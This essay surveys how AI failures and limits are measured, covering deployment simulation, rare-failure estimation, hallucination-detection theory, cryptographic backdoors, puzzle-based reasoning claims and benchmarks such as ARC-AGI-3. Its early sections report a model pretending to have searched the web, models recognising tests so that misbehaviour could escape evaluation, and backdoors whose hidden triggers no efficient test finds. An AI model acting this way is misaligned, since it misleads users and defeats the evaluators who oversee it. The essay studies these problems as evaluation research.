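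Ordinary use can also differ from the test. To predict how often a new model will misbehave, Williams and colleagues take recent conversations with an older model and have the new one write the next reply. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that these predictions were off by a median factor of 1.5. But one kind of misbehaviour, in which GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search, occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 responses, 21 times the predicted rate of 1.7. The main cause seems to have been a mismatch between the simulation and the released product, not a change in what people asked.

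A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of the records from real conversations. A model that misbehaved only when it saw no sign of a test could pass any number of recognisable ones. The rule of three therefore cannot be applied to such tests without further evidence, although the ability to recognise tests does not prove that a model misbehaves in this way. Simulated conversations are a better basis for a bound, since GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1 percent of them as tests.

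### Estimating rare failures

A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate lower rates without collecting far more samples.

Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, then correct for the change. If an answer is 1,000 times as likely in the altered model as in the original, each occurrence counts as one thousandth. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 samples from the original model with no harmful answers would only give an upper bound of 0.6 percent. Each estimate applies to one request, and even a harmless rewording can change the risk by several orders of magnitude.

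Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of requests to a much larger one. They measure how likely each request is to produce a harmful answer, even if it produced none in the test, and project how the highest of these probabilities will rise as the number of requests grows. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. This method also assumes that the test requests come from the same source as the real ones.

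Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, divide a rare event into stages. If an event requires nine stages, and each has a one-in-ten chance once the previous one has happened, its probability is one in a billion, but each one-in-ten chance is easy to measure. They studied probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, though only in small transformers with up to four layers. The event was a particular token being the model's top-ranked output. Some older methods that search for inputs that produce the event found none and estimated its probability as zero, which would be falsely reassuring in a safety test.

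None of these methods would reveal a cryptographic backdoor. Its trigger practically never occurs by chance, so an estimated failure rate close to zero would be correct for random inputs, but the person with the key could still use the backdoor at will.

### Learning to detect hallucinations

Even a detector with unlimited time can fail because it has the wrong kind of information. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study a detector that must determine whether a language model ever says anything false. They represent the truth as a set of statements, and the model as the set of everything it might say. The detector knows which sets could be the truth, but not which one is.

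The detector receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. It can check whether a given statement belongs to a set on the list or to the model's outputs. After each new statement, it classifies the model as hallucinating or not. It succeeds "in the limit" if its classification is always correct from some point on.

In their example, the statements are whole numbers, and the possible truths are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. Suppose the truth is the multiples of 2. A model that outputs the multiples of 4 never hallucinates, but a model that outputs the multiples of 3 does, because its outputs include odd numbers such as 3 and 9.

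A detector does work for this list by the criterion Karbasi and colleagues use, although they say that none does. It finds the greatest common divisor of the numbers so far and guesses that the true set is that divisor's multiples. After 12 and 20, it guesses the multiples of 4. When 6 appears, it switches to the multiples of 2, and it never switches again because all the remaining numbers are even. Meanwhile, it goes through the whole numbers in order and checks whether the model outputs any that its current guess excludes.

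The example does show why success in the limit sets no deadline for reaching the right answer. The sequence might start 4, 8, 12, 16 and contain only multiples of 4 for a million steps before 2 appears. Until then, the detector would wrongly flag a model that outputs all the even numbers. Even after the detector's guess is right, there is no way to tell that it is final, because an odd number might still appear.

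For some other lists of possible truths, an opponent can defeat any detector. One such list contains the set of all whole numbers from 1 upwards, the set of those not divisible by 2, the set of those not divisible by 3, and so on. The model in this example outputs every whole number, so it hallucinates unless the truth is the first set on the list.

1. Show 1, 2, 3 and so on until the detector declares that the model does not hallucinate. It must do this eventually, in case the truth is all whole numbers.
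2. Suppose it does so after 100. Continue, but leave out the multiples of 101 until the detector declares that the model hallucinates. It must do this eventually, in case the truth is the numbers not divisible by 101.
3. Show the numbers left out and start again from the first number not yet shown, replacing 101 with a larger number each time.

If this continues forever, every whole number appears, so the correct set is all whole numbers. But the detector keeps changing its answer and never settles on that set.

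Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector exists exactly when a learner can identify the true set in the limit from true statements alone. Dana Angluin determined in 1980 which lists of candidate sets allow this, and few do.

A detector that also sees false statements labelled as false can eventually settle on the right answer for every list. It reports no hallucination until it sees a labelled falsehood that the model outputs, then permanently changes its answer. If the true statements are the numbers not divisible by 101, the detector is right once it sees a multiple of 101 labelled as false. But the first such multiple might be the billionth statement, and if the model never errs, the detector can never confirm that.

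Karbasi and colleagues conclude that detectors need feedback from experts who label errors. Their theorem supports this only loosely, because it assumes that all possible statements eventually get labeled, and experts can label only a small share of them.

A practical detector can offer a weaker guarantee with a finite amount of data. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, compare several answers to the same question, since a model that is guessing often gives a different answer each time. They set the alarm threshold using only questions that the model answers correctly. With enough of these questions, they can limit false alarms to a chosen rate, such as 10 percent. The detector is not guaranteed to catch any particular share of the errors, and it would probably miss a false answer that the model gives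 every time.

### Decidability and detectability

Decidable and undecidable failures can each be detectable or undetectable in practice. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Detectable | Undetectable |
|---|---|---|
| **Decidable** | Whether a small change to the input can alter the output of an aircraft collision-warning network in a specified way. Verification tools can settle such questions. | Whether a network with a cryptographic backdoor ever differs from the original. Trying every input would reveal this, but no efficient test does if the cryptography is secure. |
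| **Undecidable** | Whether a program can run forever. No algorithm is right about every program, but termination tools settle most of the programs in their competitions. | Whether a program that accepts inputs of any length ever responds to a cryptographically hidden trigger. No algorithm is right about every program, and no efficient test finds the trigger if the cryptography is secure. |

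## What would "a cognitive reasoning limitation of AI" have to mean?

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs on the first, arranged by size with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so three discs take 7 moves and twenty take over a million.

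Whether an AI system can solve the Tower of Hanoi depends on what tools it has and how many discs there are. A language model with a programming tool can solve it for any number of discs by writing a short program. Without the tool, the same model might list 31 correct moves for five discs but make an illegal move with eight. The phrase "cognitive reasoning limitations of AI systems" in Vassilev's abstract doesn't specify the tools or the size of the problem.

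### What a testable claim specifies

A claim about a limit can be tested if it states six things:

- the system, which may be a trained network alone or a particular deployed system
- the family of tasks, described well enough that two people would agree on whether a new task belongs to it
- the resources allowed, such as time, length of output and number of attempts
- the standard of success, which may be every case, most cases or a given error rate
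- the scope, which may be one version of one model, every network with a certain architecture, or any algorithm at all
- whether people share the limit under similar conditions

For example, someone might claim that a certain version of a model, with no tools and at most 64,000 tokens per reply, solves fewer than 5 percent of ten-disc puzzles, while most people with pencil and paper solve them. Anyone with access to the model and some volunteers could test this claim.

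Many authors present a limit of AI as a difference between machines and minds, so it matters whether people have the same limit. A limit that people share may still be important, but it isn't evidence of such a difference.

### Five kinds of limit

The scope of a claim determines what evidence it needs.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm can do it | A proof that covers every algorithm | Deciding for every program whether it halts |
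| No algorithm can do it within the resources | A proof of the minimum time, memory or output, with any unproved assumptions stated | Listing the moves for twenty discs, one at a time, in 64,000 tokens |
| This architecture cannot do it | A proof that covers every possible setting of the weights, for networks of realistic size | Reliably combining two lookups in large tables with one small transformer layer |
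| Training does not find it | Evidence that suitable weights exist, and failures across many training runs or a proof about the training method | Small transformers that learn to add short numbers and then do worse on longer ones |
| This model did not do it when tested | A record of the model's version, settings, prompts and results | A model that fails all 25 of its attempts at a ten-disc puzzle |

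If no algorithm can do a task, then no architecture can do it and no training will produce a model that can. The reverse does not hold. A model's failure on a test doesn't show that its architecture is incapable, because the failure may disappear with a different prompt, more training or a larger network. Guerzhoy's taxonomy of sceptical arguments also separates several of these claims, but it covers arguments about what is possible, not reports of failed tests.

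In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), a small language model trained on puzzles solved only one of nine Tower of Hanoi problems, the one with a single disc and a single move. The paper explains that longer solutions need a recursive method that a direct mapping from puzzle to answer "cannot represent". But the two-disc solution has only three moves, and a network can store it. The result is therefore evidence about what this training run found, but the paper treats it as evidence about what the architecture can represent.

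### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. Most people can't follow "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit escaped" when they first hear it. But they understand "The mouse that the cat bit escaped", and with a pencil and time they can work out the longer sentence by the same rules. Chomsky attributed such failures to limited memory, not to a gap in the speaker's grammar.

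Psychologists make the same distinction. Jean Piaget showed young children two equal rows of counters, spread one row out, and asked whether the rows still had the same number. Many said the longer row had more. In 1974 James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson repeated the test with a toy bear that seemed to disturb the row by accident, and many more children answered correctly. Some children who failed the original test may have thought the adult wanted a different answer because the adult had moved the counters before asking about them.

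Language models also fail some tests for reasons that have little to do with the problem. If a model solves a puzzle when it can keep its notes and fails when the testers delete them, it would be misleading to say it can't solve the puzzle. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines are unfair unless they allow for such differences.

However, the distinction between competence and performance can excuse any failure, because a defender can always say that the model had the competence but something prevented it from using it. Linguists had a detailed theory of grammar and independent evidence about the limits of human memory, but nobody has a comparable account of what a trained network knows about the Tower of Hanoi. Performance can also overstate competence, because a model may have memorised the answer. And someone who wants to leave a system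 running unattended needs to know how often it fails, whatever its competence.

A defender can answer the first objection by naming the obstacle in advance and then removing it. If the model then succeeds on new problems, the earlier failure was a performance failure, and if it still fails, the defender's explanation was wrong.

### Is the limit one of reasoning?

The same method helps to separate reasoning from other causes of failure. Suppose a model looks at a photograph of mugs and miscounts the ones without steam. We can instead give it a written list of the mugs, each marked as steaming or not. If it now counts correctly, the problem was perception. If a model fails a chemistry question, we can supply the facts it needs. If it fails to print a very long answer, we can ask for a shorter one that requires the same reasoning steps. A failure that persists after all these changes is probably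 a failure of reasoning, especially if it gets worse as the problem requires more steps of inference.

Whether a failure counts as a failure of reasoning sometimes depends on what we mean by reasoning. A person who knows the method for the Tower of Hanoi but loses track after 40 moves has failed to carry out the procedure. Some people would call this a failure of reasoning and others a slip, so anyone claiming a reasoning limitation should specify whether they mean an inability to find a procedure or to carry one out.

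### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple gave four puzzles of adjustable size to language models that write out their reasoning. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy fell to almost zero once a puzzle passed a certain size, which differed between models. The prompts stated the rules in text, so missing facts and poor vision were unlikely causes. The table shows roughly where the collapse began for three of the puzzles.

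| Puzzle | Size at which accuracy collapsed | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 7 or 8 discs | 127 or 255 |
| Swapping red and blue checkers along a row | 4 of each colour | 24 |
| River Crossing | 3 actors and their 3 agents | 11 |

In River Crossing, the actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.

Near the point of collapse, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting a correct method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be encountering "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

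Lawsen (2025) made two main objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus. The first was that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the Apple team had marked models as failing for not solving an impossible puzzle. The second was that the models had to print very long lists of moves. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a program that solves the fifteen-disc puzzle, they nearly always got it right, though he ran only a few trials.

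The objection about impossible puzzles is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles in a revised version. But they noted that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved.

The objection about length is weaker. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, the solution for eight discs takes about 2,550 tokens, and the models had up to 64,000, enough for up to twelve discs. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that models cut long answers short even when they have tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first error came at around move 40 of the 255 for eight discs, which suggests that the models were making mistakes rather than stopping early. They have since dropped puzzles with more than twelve discs.

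The program Lawsen asked for is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model could reproduce it from memory. Producing the program shows that a model can solve the puzzle if it can run code, but it is weak evidence that the model could work out the method itself.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the objection about length by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. When two copies of the model worked together, they had trouble starting at four discs and often moved the same discs back and forth endlessly.

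In River Crossing, the same model reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four people, but had difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. The larger puzzle is easier because it can be solved by repeating a simple pattern, in which two pairs cross and one pair rows back, for 197 crossings. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle needs.

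Performance can also collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that each extra disc doubles the number of moves, so errors compound quickly. A model that got each move right with a probability of 99 percent would have a 73 percent chance of a perfect solution with five discs, 28 percent with seven, 8 percent with eight and about 1 in 30,000 with ten. A constant error rate can't be the full explanation, because it would not make the first mistake come earlier in a larger puzzle, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with ten discs but went wrong within 50 with twelve.

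If compounding errors are the main problem, a system that corrects them should do much better. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes one that completed the twenty-disc puzzle. It uses separate language model calls for each move, discards replies that show signs of trouble, and accepts an answer once it leads every other by a set number of votes. If each vote is right 99 percent of the time and errors are independent, requiring a four-vote lead reduces the chance of a wrong move to about 1 in 96 million, and the chance of any mistake in the puzzle's 1,048,575 moves to about 1 percent.

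The Apple results support the claim that certain models available in early 2025, without tools and with up to 64,000 tokens, usually made mistakes in the Tower of Hanoi with more than about eight discs, even when given the method. This is evidence of a limitation in carrying out long procedures, but it does not establish a barrier for the architecture or for training. Without a comparable test of people, we also can't say how many of them could write out the 255 moves that eight discs require without a mistake.

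### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games without instructions. A player sees a grid of coloured cells, chooses one action at a time, and has to work out the rules and the goal. The games contain no words or numbers, and nothing moves between turns, so that knowledge and quick reactions matter as little as possible.

When the ARC Prize Foundation released the games in March 2026, its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that people could solve all of them and that frontier AI systems scored below 1 percent. These results measure different things. The result for people means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished every level. The AI score depends on how many actions the system takes. If a typical successful person needs 10 actions for a level and the system needs 20, the system scores (10/20)², or 25 percent, on that level.

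*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games by the same method. Even so, the gap in March was large. The people running the tests stopped a system once it had used five times as many actions as a person, so a system that finished every level would have scored at least 4 percent. Scores below 1 percent mean that the models failed to finish most levels.

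The results then improved quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at release | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The 100 percent figure comes from ARC Prize's table of results. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the organisation's figure of 70.3 percent for the standard setup.

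The standard setup keeps only the notes the model writes and discards the rest of its reasoning after each action. The adapted setup also keeps the hidden reasoning, and summarises older material when the context fills up. OpenAI noticed in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game again at every move. On the public games, the adapted setup raised its score from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the two setups measure different things. The standard setup compares all models under the same minimal conditions and also tests how well they decide what to write down. The adapted setup tests a model with the memory features its developer built for it. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 percent in the standard setup and 98.0 percent in the adapted one, so a claim about what it can do on these games means little unless the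 setup is stated.

Memory accounts for only part of the improvement. Better models raised the best score on the standard setup alone from 0.5 to 70.3 percent.

A setup can also contain part of the solution. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent on its own and 97.1 percent with software that researchers at Duke University had designed around other games in the set. In another game, it scored 0 percent with and without the software. The first result suggests that the model could read the grid well enough to play that game. But the successful system included strategies that people had supplied, so its success is not evidence that the model could have found them.

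ARC Prize had expected that AI would still need more actions than people even after it could finish the games. But in September, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96 percent of levels in the adapted setup. The low scores in March therefore reflected the models and setup of that month rather than a limit of language models in general. ARC Prize does not regard the September result as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals that much of life lacks.

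### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can answer easy questions every time. Its 544 questions are in 136 groups of four similar questions, such as four about the colours of letters in a sign. Each model answered every question six times without tools. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would give sixteen correct answers in a row, four for each question in a group.

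The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they got all sixteen answers right in only 86 percent of groups. Much of this drop follows from requiring sixteen correct answers. A model that was right 97 percent of the time, with errors falling at random, would get all sixteen right only about 61 percent of the time. The models did better because their errors cluster on particular questions.

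Kelly and colleagues conclude that models rarely lack the underlying ability, because the best ones solve nearly every group at least once in sixteen tries. That test is lenient, since someone guessing among four options would be right at least once in sixteen tries 99 percent of the time. Most of the questions are harder to guess, but the groups in which a model failed provide better evidence. Among the top twelve models, most of these groups had only one question that the model ever got wrong, and it answered the other three correctly on all six tries.

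But many of the remaining errors are systematic rather than occasional slips. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8 percent of single tries and got 97.5 percent of questions right four times out of four, so it failed the same few questions nearly every time. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, though they rarely failed the other three. Something about that question causes the models to fail, and calling the failure a lapse in performance does not explain the cause.

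Most of the errors appear to come from perception. One language model classified 73 percent of the wrong answers as misreadings of an image, and a second model classified almost the same share that way. The effect of extra reasoning fits this explanation, since more reasoning doesn't help much if the model has misread the picture. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned briefly instead of at length, its consistency score fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent on questions about images.

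The exam also can't show that people are more reliable. People answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly on one try, and nobody tested them on repeated tries or on the variants. If their mistakes were random, they would give sixteen correct answers in a row only about 21 percent of the time, though real mistakes probably cluster too. The scores don't give an error rate for everyday questions either, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. They found that leading models of late 2026, without tools, still make repeated mistakes on some simple questions, mostly about images.

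### What the NIST theorem supports

Vassilev's claim about reasoning needs the same details. Chaitin's theorem, the part of Vassilev's proof that works, supplies them. The system is a fixed, sound checker, and the tasks are to prove that particular strings have high Kolmogorov complexity. The checker has unlimited time and memory, and it succeeds only if it verifies every true statement of this kind. The scope is any algorithm that works as such a checker.

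People who accept only what one such checker verifies have the same limit, and Vassilev himself writes that AI systems are limited "in ways similar to humans".

An accurate version of the phrase in his abstract would therefore not mention AI or cognition. It would say:

If a fixed program accepts a statement only with a valid proof, and never accepts a false statement, then there is a number L such that the program never accepts a proof that any specific string has Kolmogorov complexity above L. Yet all but finitely many strings have complexity above L.
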